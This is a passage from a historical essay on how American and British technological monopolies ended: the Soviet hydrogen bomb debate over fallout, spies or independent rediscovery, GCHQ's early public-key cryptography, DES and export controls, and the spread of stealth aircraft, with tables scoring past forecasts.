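Hirsch and Mathews proposed that the Americans revealed the secret by testing Mike. Debris from an atmospheric test spreads around the world, and its atoms carry traces of what happened inside the bomb. Mike's fusion fuel was so dense when it burned that uranium atoms absorbed many neutrons and turned into unusual heavy atoms. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that a competent group could have inferred from such atoms that the fuel had been compressed, which he called the "key to the whole business". He thought the Soviets would have needed about three years to use the information, though he said he could not prove that they had used it.

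American officials had worried before the test that the Soviets would learn from its debris. Vannevar Bush urged the secretary of state to postpone Mike, partly because American scientists had identified the type of the first Soviet atomic bomb from its debris. Oppenheimer also thought that the Soviets "would get a lot of information out of it". The US Air Force's *Detection and Identification of IVY (Mike)* (1952), a staff study from August of that year, examined whether debris collected far away would identify Mike as thermonuclear. The Atomic Energy Commission treated the exact time and place of the test as highly sensitive because they would help the Soviets interpret the fallout. When the news leaked, the commission's chairman asked the FBI to find the source, as *Weekly document ivy mike leak 1952* (2012) describes.

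Mark doubted that the Soviets could have worked out Mike's construction from its debris, according to Time's *The Master Spy Who Failed*. He may have been less sure in 1974. De Geer (1991) says in *The Radioactive Signature of the Hydrogen Bomb* that Mark left an audience that year with the feeling that fallout could reveal the secret.

De Geer, who analysed fallout for the Swedish defence research establishment, had a narrower objection to Bethe's version. Swedish physicists had worked out for themselves that fusion fuel must be compressed, but they could not tell from this how to do it. American scientists published their discovery of new elements in Mike's debris in 1955, yet the design remained secret for more than 20 years after that. De Geer thought surviving material from the fission bomb would have been a better clue, because it would show that the two stages had been apart. He found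 signs of such material in the debris of a Chinese test of 1976. He still considered it highly probable that fallout had helped to spread the hydrogen bomb.

Soviet documents have since made that unlikely for the Soviet Union. Kurchatov, Baranov and colleagues described what they had learned from American debris in a report to their superiors, *On the Properties of the Atomic Bombs Detonated on the Marshall Islands* (1955). Soviet aircraft first collected debris from Mike in March 1953, at least four months after the test. They measured about half a microcurie of activity, but a thorough analysis of the isotopes needed about 50. The Soviets made their first systematic study between March and June 1954, after Sakharov and Zeldovich had written their memo.

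Aircraft with filters flew about 390,000 kilometres over the Soviet Union and China to collect debris from the American tests of two-stage bombs in spring 1954. In their report, Soviet scientists correctly concluded that the bombs were thermonuclear, but they judged them similar to the Sloika and did not mention two stages. Kurchatov, who knew the Soviet programme's secrets, approved the report. Wellerstein and Geist found that even after the Soviets had their own two-stage design, they remained unsure whether American bombs worked the same way.

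The historian Mark Kramer has suggested a compromise, in which the Soviets had the idea themselves but got some help from the fallout of the largest 1954 test, Bravo. The January memo proposed using one bomb to compress another, but the Soviets at first thought a shock wave would do the compressing and only later turned to radiation. Bravo came on 1 March 1954, so its debris could have helped with that later step. But Soviet scientists got only tiny quantities of the debris, and they thought it came from something like the Sloika.

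### Another spy, or Sakharov's group

In their 2009 book *The Nuclear Express*, Thomas Reed, a former weapon designer, and Danny Stillman, a Los Alamos physicist, claimed that an unnamed Soviet agent at Los Alamos had passed on the secret of the hydrogen bomb, and that the two words "radiation implosion" would have been enough. A panel of historians and a physicist discussed the claim at Harvard that May, according to the Harvard Gazette's *How'd the Russians get the H-bomb?*. Kramer pointed out that the book had no footnotes and said there was no evidence for such a spy. Holloway agreed that there was no real evidence. He also rejected the theory that fallout from the Mike test had tipped off the Soviets, and found it persuasive that they had done the work themselves.

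One real loss of secrets came at about the right time to have helped the Soviet program. In January 1953 the physicist John Wheeler lost a top-secret document about the new hydrogen bomb on a train (American Institute of Physics, *How the Nation’s Hydrogen Bomb Secrets Disappeared*, 2019). The FBI never solved the case (Gorelik, *“Different minds” in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story*, 2020). But if the document had reached Moscow, it is hard to see why Kurchatov would have approved a report two years later that likened the American bombs to the Sloika.

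Wellerstein and Geist make another good point against the theory that a spy gave the Soviets the design. After Sakharov became a famous dissident, the Soviet security services would have had every reason to say that he had built his bomb from stolen plans, but they never did.

The best explanation is therefore independent rediscovery, and the work on the Sloika makes it plausible. Sakharov's group knew that ordinary explosives could not compress the Sloika enough, and the strongest alternative they had was a fission bomb. The sketch in the January 1954 memo shows an atomic bomb at one end of a heavy box and what looks like a Sloika at the other. The Americans, who had given their own version of the layered bomb little attention, reached the same design by a different route. Bethe underestimated the Soviets because he assumed that the American route was the only one.

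Nobody is sure which Soviet physicist had the idea. Lev Feoktistov, who worked on the project, recalled rumours that credited Zeldovich, Sakharov, both or someone else. Sakharov told the Harvard physicist Richard Wilson that he was not certain where it came from, but thought the Soviets had reached it independently of the Americans.

### What would American restraint have cost?

York argued in 1975 that the United States would have lost little if Truman had taken Oppenheimer's advice and not rushed to build the hydrogen bomb. In the alternative history York considered most probable, the United States does not conduct the Mike test in 1952. The Soviets still test the Sloika in August 1953, American scientists detect it from its fallout, and the government starts a crash programme with broad support. York thought that programme would take no longer than the real one, since physicists would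 have better computers and more experimental results. The United States would first test a two-stage bomb between September 1955 and April 1956. The Soviets would not follow until 1957 or 1958, because they would not have learned from Mike that a better design existed.

York also described the worst plausible case, in which the Soviets did not need Mike and still tested their two-stage bomb in 1955. The Americans might then have been about five months behind. York thought this would not have upset the nuclear balance, because it takes a country several years to go from a first test to a large number of weapons, and the Americans already had a large stock of fission bombs, including the 500-kiloton type.

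Soviet records make York's worst case more likely than he thought. The order to test the Sloika came before Mike, the Soviets seem to have learned little from Mike's fallout, and their two-stage idea grew out of the Sloika. Mike may still have sped up the Soviet programme by making Soviet leaders more impatient, but a Soviet delay until 1957 or 1958 now looks optimistic. York's main conclusion still holds even if the Soviets were fast, provided the Americans would have had the two-stage idea soon after they needed it. Ulam and Teller had the idea while working on a programme that Truman had already ordered, and if Bethe was right that luck played a large part, a later programme might have taken longer.

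Bush thought testing Mike had a different drawback. He had hoped for an agreement with the Soviets not to test thermonuclear weapons. Each side could have checked that the other was complying by watching for explosions. He later called the decision to go ahead a "grave error" because it ended the possibility of such an agreement.

### Britain, China and France

Three more countries had tested hydrogen bombs by 1968. The table shows how long each country took to go from its first fission test to its first test of a large fusion device, with November 1955 as the Soviet fusion date. De Geer gives the British, Chinese and French fusion dates.

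| Country | First fission test | First fusion test | Interval in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 88 |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 75 |
| Britain | October 1952 | May 1957 | 55 |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 32 |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 102 |

France tested an atomic bomb more than four years before China did, but took more than three times as long to go from that test to a hydrogen bomb. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that it "took the French forever" and that he could not explain how the Chinese had done it so quickly.

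Bethe thought the British had learned from the debris of Soviet tests. The Americans gave Britain samples from every Soviet test, and in 1960 British scientists told Bethe that they had got the idea of compression from the test of November 1955. Hirsch and Mathews say that Britain then took about three years, as long as the gap between Mike and the Soviet bomb. It actually took less than 18 months, less time than the Americans or the Soviets needed to get from idea to test. Either the British already had much of the design and the debris confirmed it, or Bethe's recollection is not quite right.

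Bethe and De Geer both link the French delay to a shortage of fallout to study. The French collected debris on the ground, where there was less to find, and the Americans shared none of theirs. After 1963 the Partial Test Ban Treaty ended American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere, so there was little new debris to collect. De Geer suggests that debris from the Chinese test of June 1967 may have helped the French. They tested their own bomb 14 months later, so if he is right, their work must already have been well advanced.

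But a shortage of debris cannot explain why China was so much faster, since China did not test its first atomic bomb until after the treaty. Liu Xiyao, who ran the Chinese hydrogen bomb project, said that China had obtained no secret technical data but had learned from reports published abroad. He also said that the Chinese had the "necessary fundamentals" that the other powers had used from the outset of their own project. De Geer thinks this might mean that the Soviets had passed on the basic ideas before they stopped helping China's nuclear programme, though Liu did not say that.

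A simpler explanation is that the interval is partly misleading, because it starts with the first fission test. A country that works on both weapons at once therefore looks quicker than one that works on them in turn. Chinese physicists had begun theoretical work on fusion by the end of 1960, almost four years before their first fission test. From then, China took about six and a half years to test a hydrogen bomb, which is longer than the Soviet interval in the table.

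## Strong cryptography, 1970 to 2000

Independent rediscovery almost certainly ended a British monopoly in cryptography, as it probably did the American monopoly on the two-stage hydrogen bomb. In the early 1970s, three employees of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out how two people could exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. American academics had found and published the same methods by 1977. The US government then tried for more than twenty years to slow the spread of strong encryption.

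No country ever had a monopoly on strong codes, since the major powers made their own and Swiss firms sold cipher machines abroad. But governments had a near-monopoly on strong codes relative to private users. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, held this near-monopoly. NSA staff wrote in a secret 1981 text that it had lasted from the early 1950s until about 1970.

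### Keys, padlocks and prime numbers

Encryption uses a key, a number that the users keep secret, to turn a readable message into a coded one. In conventional encryption the same key encodes and decodes the message, so the sender and receiver must first share it safely, for example by courier. This key-distribution problem grows quickly with the size of the network. Giving every pair among 1,000 people its own key means delivering 499,500 keys.

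Public-key encryption avoids the problem by using one key to lock a message and another to unlock it. Singh's *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography* compares it to a padlock. Bob leaves open padlocks at every post office and keeps the only key. Alice puts her message in a box and snaps one of Bob's padlocks shut on it, and then only Bob can open the box.

The best-known mathematical padlock is RSA, named after Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). With very small numbers it works like this:

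1. Bob picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get 33.
2. He subtracts 1 from each prime and multiplies the results, which gives 2 × 10 = 20.
3. He picks a number that has no factor in common with 20, such as 3, and publishes it together with 33. These two numbers are the open padlock.
4. He looks for a private number that, multiplied by 3, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. The number 7 works, because 3 × 7 = 21.
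5. Alice wants to send the number 4. She raises it to the power of 3, which gives 64, divides by 33 and sends Bob the remainder, 31.
6. Bob raises 31 to the power of 7, which gives 27,512,614,111. He divides by 33, and the remainder is 4.

An eavesdropper who could split 33 into 3 and 11 could work out Bob's private number. Splitting 33 is easy, but nobody has published a practical way for ordinary computers to split the product of two primes that each have hundreds of digits.

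A related method, the Diffie-Hellman key exchange, lets two people create a shared secret key by exchanging messages in public. Suppose everyone knows the numbers 2 and 11. Alice secretly picks 3, and Bob secretly picks 4. Each raises 2 to the power of their secret number, divides by 11 and sends the remainder, so Alice sends 8 and Bob sends 5. Alice then raises 5 to the power of 3, and Bob raises 8 to the power of 4. When they divide by 11, both get a remainder of 4, which they can use as the key to a conventional code.

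### The same invention twice

James Ellis of GCHQ was the first to work out that people could communicate securely without sharing a secret. Ellis recalled in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that managing keys was a problem for the armed forces in the 1960s, but that everyone thought doing without a shared secret was obviously impossible. He changed his mind after reading a wartime Bell Telephone report in which the receiver of a call added noise to the line to drown out the speaker, then subtracted it. This showed him that the receiver could help with the encryption. One night in bed, he thought of doing the same with ordinary codes, and proved in a few minutes that it was possible. His proof used lookup tables far too large to build, and he did not know enough number theory to find a practical version.

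Clifford Cocks found a method of public-key encryption in 1973, six weeks after joining GCHQ from doctoral work in number theory. His mentor described the problem to him one afternoon, and he solved it at home that evening. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, he says it helped that he had not realised how many people had already failed. His method was a special case of RSA. Malcolm Williamson, a colleague and childhood friend, then found a different method based on raising numbers to secret powers.

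In America, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University proposed public-key encryption at a conference in June 1976 and published their key exchange that November. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman followed with RSA in April 1977. The table uses the dates in Ellis's references.

| Invention | GCHQ paper | Public paper | Months until rediscovery | Months until Britain admitted priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
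| The idea of public-key encryption | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 77 | 335 |
| RSA | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 40 | 289 |
| Diffie-Hellman key exchange | Williamson, August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 | 256 |

The last column runs to 16 December 1997, when GCHQ began to publish the papers. GCHQ's monopoly on Cocks's method lasted 40 months, about a seventh of the 24 years that people often say his discovery stayed secret. For most of those 24 years, GCHQ was hiding only the fact that it had been first.

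Williamson's lead is harder to measure. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, says that Williamson invented something remarkably similar to Diffie-Hellman in 1974. But Williamson's note from January 1974, *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, describes a more cumbersome scheme in which a message passes between the two parties three times. Ellis writes that the simpler version came later, and that Williamson wrote it up long after thinking of it. Williamson's lead over the published version was therefore more than three months but less than 34.

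There is little reason to suspect a leak. According to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014), the NSA accepted that Diffie and Hellman had not seen classified material. Some historians were more suspicious of GCHQ because it posted only electronic versions of the papers and would not supply the originals. Diffie nevertheless accepted the British claim, according to Campbell's *Going to War over Prime Numbers*.

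### Why GCHQ gained little from its head start

GCHQ considered using Cocks's method and decided it was too expensive. Cocks thinks the decision was correct. The computers of the time would have needed special hardware and would still have been very slow, and the purpose of Ellis's idea was to save money on distributing keys.

Another explanation, from Schneier, is that the British did not see their invention as a solution to key distribution, because an army can send keys down its fixed chain of command and soldiers seldom need to exchange secrets with strangers. He overstates this, because Ellis started with the problem of key distribution. But Schneier is right that GCHQ missed the other main use of public keys, the digital signature, which proves who sent a message and which businesses that deal with strangers need as well as key distribution.

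Secrecy also cut the inventors off from expert help, whereas an academic could have asked any mathematician. Campbell quotes Williamson as writing, "I have come to doubt the whole theory of non-secret encryption". Williamson had no proof that the method was secure and wanted advice from somebody who knew more number theory.

GCHQ had shared the idea of public-key cryptography (PKC) with its allies, but the NSA was no keener on it than GCHQ was. NSA staff complained in 1981 that the keys would have to be about 1,000 bits long, that one transmission error would make a whole message unreadable, and that an impostor could supply a false key. They were "not yet prepared to accept PKC as a wave of the future". Within the decade, the American government was using RSA to exchange keys in its STU-III secure telephone.

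Military engineers outside the agencies learned of the invention from the press. An American who designed equipment for checking compliance with arms control treaties first read about digital signatures in *Scientific American* and started work immediately. By 1986, RSA was running inside American monitoring boxes around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Cocks also learned from *Scientific American* that others had found his method.

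### A secret that lasted sixteen years

IBM and the NSA kept a different discovery to themselves for much longer. In 1973 the US National Bureau of Standards asked industry for a code to protect unclassified government data. IBM's entry became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977, and banks around the world adopted it.

The NSA had mixed motives when it helped IBM design DES. According to the NSA's declassified history, some staff feared that foreign governments, drug traffickers and terrorists would use a good standard. Others were more worried by the recent discovery that the Soviets were stealing information from American telephone calls on a large scale. The agency strengthened DES against every attack except brute force (trying every possible key). It also asked IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48. They settled on 56 bits, which allowed only 1/256 as many keys as 64 bits would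 have.

Differential cryptanalysis was one of the attacks that DES had to resist. The attacker chooses many pairs of messages that differ in a known way and feeds them to a machine that encrypts them with the secret key. DES mixes in the key by a kind of addition, so the key cancels out at that step when the attacker compares the two messages in a pair. The differences then pass through lookup tables that produce some output differences more often than others. For one table and one input difference, the same output difference appears in 8 of 32 cases, when an even spread would give 2. The attacker can deduce parts of the key by following the most likely differences through all 16 rounds of scrambling.

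Coppersmith revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that his team at IBM had known of differential cryptanalysis by 1974. The team chose DES's tables to defeat the attack, then kept its reasons secret after talks with the NSA because the attack worked against many other codes. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began investigating it in 1988 and publishing their results in 1990. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* reported that the attack could break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. Breaking the full 16 rounds required more than 100 trillion chosen messages, which made the attack impractical.

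The secret therefore lasted about 16 years, compared with 40 months for RSA. One likely reason is that anyone connecting computers would run into the problem of key distribution, while a new way of breaking codes had no obvious customers outside governments. NSA staff noted in 1981 that companies were usually not interested in publishing their work on codebreaking.

The design of DES may also have helped keep the attack secret. Academics studied DES more than any other public code because they suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in its tables, but DES was the one code that IBM had built to resist this attack. The first published hint came in 1988, when Bert den Boer broke a short version of FEAL, a Japanese code, by comparing pairs of related messages. Two examples are too few to show why one idea takes longer to rediscover than another, but in both cases the secrecy ended without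 a known leak.

### Keeping strong encryption scarce

The NSA tried to control academic research on cryptography before it spread. In April 1977 two of its officials visited the National Science Foundation, which had funded Hellman, but the foundation refused to give the agency control over future grants. The NSA had already missed a chance to object when it reviewed the grant application behind RSA and sent it back without comment, because the wording was too general for anyone to notice the danger.

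In July an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the engineering society that published Hellman's papers, warning that publishing research on cryptography without government approval might break weapons export law. Meyer wrote on his own initiative and did not mention his employer, but *Science* magazine identified it. Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that the university would defend him in court but could not go to jail for him. On 10 October 1977 Hellman presented his students' papers at Cornell University while the students stood silently beside him. By then MIT had offered a free report on RSA to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and 7,000 people asked for one.

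The NSA's new director, Admiral Bobby Inman, first sought a law modelled on the one that controls atomic secrets, but Congress wanted fewer restrictions on trade. He settled for a voluntary system in which researchers sent papers to the NSA before publication. By January 1982 the agency had reviewed about 25 papers and found no problem with any of them. The system lasted about ten years.

Export controls lasted longer. American law treated encryption as a munition, and until 1983 every export needed its own licence from the State Department. In 1992 the government agreed to make it easier to export mass-market software with 40-bit keys. The best account of these rules is the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), by a committee of 16 experts, 13 of whom had security clearances. The committee could find no technical reason for the 40-bit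 limit and thought it was probably a political compromise. In the summer of 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit message in eight days with about 120 workstations. A few months later an MIT student did it in the same time with one $83,000 computer.

Software was hard to control because anyone could copy it perfectly and send it abroad by telephone. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that gave ordinary users strong public-key encryption for email, and it soon spread overseas. Federal investigators spent years on the case but never charged him. In 1994 officials ruled that a textbook containing complete encryption programs could be exported freely, but that a disk with the same programs needed a licence. *NRC crypto breifing* (Decius, 1996) describes an audience member at a talk on the NRC committee's work who objected that PGP was "military strength, and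 it's out there!"

In 1993, the Clinton administration tried a compromise, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly. The government would hold copies of the keys so that police with legal authority could listen. Companies and users resisted it. The National Research Council's committee also opposed promoting this approach aggressively, though it supported trials.

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, broke a DES message with a machine that had cost less than $250,000. Rambus says the machine tested more than 92 billion keys a second, about 110,000 times as many as the MIT student's computer. It found the key after 56 hours and would have needed about nine days to try every key. In January 2000 the US government allowed companies to export encryption with keys of any length to most customers other than foreign governments, after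 a technical review.

### What officials and critics predicted

Most forecasts about cryptography had no date for the outcome, so only one of those below can be scored in months. Two come from Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, which quotes NSA and GCHQ papers.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellis, GCHQ | July 1976 | Diffie and Hellman had little idea how to make public-key encryption work | They had a working key exchange about a month later |
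| Academic critics of DES | August 1976 | About $9 million would be enough to break it | A machine costing under $250,000 broke it in 1998 |
| Robert Kibler, NSA | Winter 1979 | Others would "certainly" erode the NSA's technical advantage | Academics had rediscovered differential cryptanalysis by 1990 |
| Inman, then at the CIA | January 1982 | A "tidal wave" of outrage would bring laws against publication unless scientists accepted review | No such laws had passed by January 1994 |
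| National Research Council | May 1996 | DES was likely to be good enough for most uses for ten years | The EFF broke it after 25 months |

The committee's forecast about DES has an error of about −94 months and a ratio of 0.21. The committee reasoned that only the "most highly motivated and well-funded organizations" could keep up such attacks, but the EFF, a campaign group, built a suitable machine for the price of a house. The committee had relied partly on the time a single workstation took to break a 40-bit key, while the EFF used custom chips, which are much faster for the money. The forecast could be defended because a machine that needs days for each key does not threaten most ordinary messages, but that was not the committee's reason. The forecast mattered in practice because the committee used it to argue that DES products should be easy to export.

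The critics of 1976 were right that DES's key was too short, but they probably underestimated the cost of breaking it at the time. The committee's rule of thumb was that searching for keys gets about 1,000 times easier every 15 years. By that rule, a $9 million machine from 1976 should have cost a few hundred dollars by 1998. The EFF spent most of its budget on one-time research and design, but that explains only part of the difference between that figure and what the EFF spent.

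Inman's 1982 forecast is hard to score because it was conditional and some scientists did accept review. Gilmore (1994), in *Twelve year flashback to Admiral Bobby Inman*, thought it had failed. He pointed out that about half of the technical societies had instead changed their rules to forbid closed or censored meetings.

The NSA was right that it would lose control of the knowledge, but it expected this to hurt its work sooner than it did. Inman told Stanford Magazine that foreign countries had taken up the academics' ideas much more slowly than he expected ("You had a supply but no demand for it"), and that less of their traffic was encrypted than the agency had projected.

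### Did the controls buy time?

Critics of export controls had strong evidence that the knowledge had spread abroad. By March 1996 one company had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide and judged the foreign ones about as good as the American ones. But senior intelligence officials told the National Research Council's committee that they expected to lose access to foreign messages eventually, and that the purpose of the controls was to delay this.

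By that standard the controls had some success. The committee concluded that they had a "nontrivial impact" in slowing the use of cryptography around the world. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their other software. American companies made over half of the world's sales in information technology, and a government study found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption built in. The controls also weakened encryption inside the United States, where strong products were legal. Netscape offered its web browser with strong encryption in shops and with weak encryption for download, and far more Americans used the weak version because it was easier to get.

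The size of the delay is uncertain. The committee noted that few people used encryption in the United States either, so some of the slow growth abroad must have come from lack of interest. The controls probably made little difference to ordinary users until the mid-1990s, when online shopping gave them a reason to want encryption. From then until 2000, the controls plausibly delayed strong encryption in everyday software by up to five years. PGP was released 14 years after RSA was published, but lack of demand may explain more of that gap than the law does.

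The delay also harmed the government that imposed it, since American companies and agencies relied on the same commercial software. *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) dates the agency's change of course to the mid-1990s, when it began helping to secure private American communications after years of working against their security. Inman also changed his mind. After parts of the F-35 fighter's design were stolen, he said that if he could decide again, he would want to know how quickly the academics could get their codes into use.

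## Stealth aircraft, 1975 to 2026

The American engineers who built the first stealth aircraft used a theory that a Soviet physicist had published openly, yet the Soviet Union never put a stealth aircraft into service. The American F-117 entered service in October 1983. No other country had a stealth aircraft in service until China did, and its defence ministry announced in September 2017 that the J-20 fighter had joined the air force. The American monopoly lasted almost 34 years, about eight times as long as the one on the atomic bomb.

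### Why a small reduction is useless

A radar sends out radio waves and measures the echo. An aircraft's radar cross-section, in square metres, describes how strong that echo is. It is the area that would produce the same echo if it caught the radar's waves and scattered them equally in all directions. The cross-section changes with the angle of view, and Popular Science says designers quote the head-on figure.

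The strength of the echo follows from the radar range equation:

P = P₀GAσ / (16π²R⁴)

Here P is the power of the echo that reaches the receiver, P₀ the power the radar sends out, G a measure of how tightly it focuses the beam, A the area of its receiving antenna, σ the cross-section and R the distance. The echo weakens with the fourth power of distance because the waves spread out on the way to the aircraft and again on the way back. An aircraft at double the distance catches a quarter of the energy, and its echo weakens by another factor of four on the return. A radar can only detect echoes above some minimum power, so its maximum range is proportional to the fourth root of the cross-section.

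Suppose a radar can detect a fighter with a cross-section of 10 square metres at 400 kilometres, and the fighter flies straight at it at 900 kilometres per hour.

| Cross-section (square metres) | Detection range (km) | Warning time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 | 27 |
| 5 | 336 | 22 |
| 1 | 225 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 126 | 8 |
| 0.001 | 40 | 3 |

Halving an aircraft's radar cross-section shortens the range at which radar can detect it by only about a sixth. According to Brow, this is why most aircraft designers in the early 1970s thought reducing the cross-section was not worth much effort. Even Air Force researchers doubted that anyone could reduce it by factors of hundreds or thousands.

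In 1974 the Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, set out to cut the range at which Soviet radars could detect an American aircraft by a factor of ten. This meant shrinking the aircraft's radar cross-section by a factor of 10,000, as in the last row of the table. Westwick (2021), in *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies*, notes that an aircraft physically 10,000 times smaller would be the size of a gnat. A radar with a tenth of the range covers a hundredth of the area, so the defender would need 100 times as many radars to leave no gaps, or radars 10,000 times as powerful.

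Most of the reduction in radar echo comes from the aircraft's shape. A flat metal panel reflects radio waves like a mirror, so tilting it the right way sends most of the energy away from the radar. Right-angled corners, such as the one between a tail fin and a tailplane, increase the echo because they send the waves back the way they came. Engine fans also produce strong echoes, so designers bury the engines inside the body. Coatings remove part of the remaining echo by absorbing radio waves and turning them into heat, though Westwick considers materials less important than shape. German designers tried an absorbent skin during the Second World War, made of carbon, sawdust and glue between layers of plywood.

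### A Soviet theory in an American aircraft

Tilting the panels does not remove the echo from their edges. Physical optics, the usual method of calculating an echo, treated each patch of metal facing the radar as part of an infinite flat mirror and treated the current on the far side as zero. It therefore left out the extra currents that radio waves create near an edge.

Ufimtsev (1962), in *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction*, found a way to account for the waves scattered by edges. He treated each short stretch of edge as part of an infinitely long wedge, a case that mathematicians had already solved exactly. Where necessary, he added the effect of waves from one edge striking another. He applied the method to strips, disks, cylinders and cones, and compared his results with experiments. According to the book's foreword, the results were of interest for radar, and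 in some cases the edge currents produced most of the scattered field, not just a small correction to it. This is true of a stealth aircraft because its panels direct the main reflection away from the radar.

A Moscow publisher sold Ufimtsev's book openly, and the US Air Force translated it in 1971. Three years later, engineers at Lockheed's Skunk Works, the company's secret design shop, began to design an aircraft made entirely of flat facets, using a computer program to calculate its radar cross-section. Ben Rich, who ran the Skunk Works, wrote in his memoirs that "the idea that redefined aerial warfare" came from Ufimtsev's work, according to The Moscow Times' *Soviet Scientist Unlocked the Secret of Stealth*. Westwick, however, says Lockheed's rival Northrop made particular use of the theory. Northrop lost the first competition to Lockheed, mainly because it gave its aerodynamics experts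 more say over the shape, so the theory alone did not determine who could build a stealth aircraft.

Ufimtsev was a Soviet author, and his book was available in the Soviet Union nine years before it was translated. He later said that senior Soviet designers had been "absolutely uninterested in my theories". But they did have the knowledge. The CIA's *Soviet Work on Radar Cross Section Reduction* (1984) judged from published literature that Soviet understanding of the theory was as good as American understanding. *Antiradar Camouflage*, by another Soviet author, Stepanov, covered ways to reduce cross-sections and described the American test range for measuring them.

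Some Americans also showed little interest in stealth at first. Kelly Johnson, the founder of the Skunk Works, insisted that aerodynamics should determine an aircraft's shape, and Lockheed's managers overcame that view only by explicitly putting radar experts in charge. The Americans had a stronger reason than the Soviets to change their minds, because Soviet-made missiles had shot down many American-built aircraft over Vietnam and in the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. Soviet leaders planned to defend their own airspace with radars and missiles and relied on nuclear weapons for much of their striking power, so they had less need for an aircraft that could evade a dense radar network.

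Weaker computers may also have held the Soviets back. Lockheed needed computers to add up the radar echoes from the aircraft's facets, and to help fly it, since it was too unstable for a pilot to control unaided. But in 1983 American intelligence judged that Soviet military technology in general was about five years behind the West's, according to the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*. A five-year lag behind the F-117 would have put a Soviet stealth aircraft in service in 1988. The actual delay was much longer, and weak demand explains it better than backward technology does.

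### When the monopoly ended

| Aircraft | Country | First flight | In service |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-117 | United States | December 1977 (prototype) | October 1983 |
| B-2 bomber | United States | July 1989 | 1997 |
| F-22 fighter | United States | September 1997 | December 2005 |
| Su-57 fighter | Russia | January 2010 | December 2020 |
| J-20 fighter | China | January 2011 | September 2017 |

The American monopoly on stealth aircraft lasted about as long whether measured by first flight or by entry into service. The American prototype, Have Blue, first flew 32 years before the Su-57, and the F-117 entered service 34 years before the J-20. The choice of aircraft to compare matters more. The F-117 was a slow attack aircraft that could not fight other aircraft, while the J-20 is a fighter, and its nearest American equivalent, the F-22, entered service only 12 years before it. No rival is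 known to operate a stealth bomber, so the American monopoly on those has continued since the 1990s.

Russia has struggled to produce the Su-57. It ordered 76 in 2019, but the first production aircraft crashed that December before delivery, and deliveries since then have been slow. Some Western analysts doubt that the Su-57 is as stealthy as the American fighters.

China has moved much faster. Outside estimates of the J-20 fleet in 2025 ranged from about 200 to 300. A land-based version of a second stealth fighter, the J-35, appeared in public in 2024, and a J-35 took off by catapult from the aircraft carrier *Fujian* in 2025. In December 2024, photographs showed two large tailless combat aircraft flying over Chinese cities, apparently prototypes of the next generation. By late 2026 China had also shown an upgraded J-20 and was the only country besides the United States with two types of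 stealth fighter of its own.

### What Americans and Chinese predicted

Harold Brown, the American defence secretary, announced the stealth programme on 22 August 1980. He predicted that stealth aircraft would defeat every Soviet air defence system likely to be deployed in the 1980s, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Invisible Airplane Issue* (1980). No war with the Soviet Union tested this prediction, but Iraq's radars and missiles did not bring down any F-117s in 1991. Analysts in Congress doubted that a stealth bomber could be ready before the mid-1990s, which was about right. They also thought that lasers on aircraft or satellites might be able to shoot it down by then, but no such laser was in service at that time.

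American experts in the 1980s generally assumed that the Soviets would build stealth aircraft too. Brow quotes an American assessment from 1984 that any Soviet programme was probably at a very early stage, and that deployment "probably would not occur until the 1990s". In its February 1984 paper, the CIA also predicted that by 1990 the Soviets would probably coat some existing aircraft and cruise missiles with absorbent material and cut their head-on cross-section by a factor of ten. By the fourth-root rule, this would reduce detection range by 44%. The prediction is hard to check because the CIA expected the treated aircraft to look almost unchanged.

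There was at least one false alarm, in 1986, when an industry newsletter reported that American satellites had photographed what some analysts took for a prototype Soviet stealth fighter (Los Angeles Times' *Soviet ‘Stealth’ Plane Believed Spotted*). The first Russian stealth fighter flew 24 years later, in 2010. In November 1986, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Stealth in the Nick of Time* reported that most American experts expected the Soviets to develop both their own stealth aircraft and defences against stealth.

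In July 2009 the US defence secretary, Robert Gates, told the Economic Club of Chicago that China would have no aircraft comparable to the F-22 or F-35 by 2020, and only a handful by 2025. That November General He Weirong, deputy commander of the Chinese air force, said on state television that China's new fighter would enter service in eight to ten years.

The table scores the dated forecasts. Forecasts from 1984 and 1994 count from the middle of those years, and "by 2020" means 1 January 2020.

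| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Outcome | Error in months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American assessment | 1984 | Soviet stealth aircraft in the 1990s at the earliest | Russian Su-57, December 2020 | +252 to +372 | 2.4 to 6.6 |
| Rich | 1994 | About 20 years until a missile could shoot down an F-117 | Serbian missile, March 1999 | −183 | 0.24 |
| Gates | July 2009 | No comparable Chinese fighter by 2020 | J-20, September 2017 | −27 | 0.78 |
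| He | November 2009 | 8 to 10 years | J-20, September 2017 | −1 to −25 | 0.99 to 0.79 |
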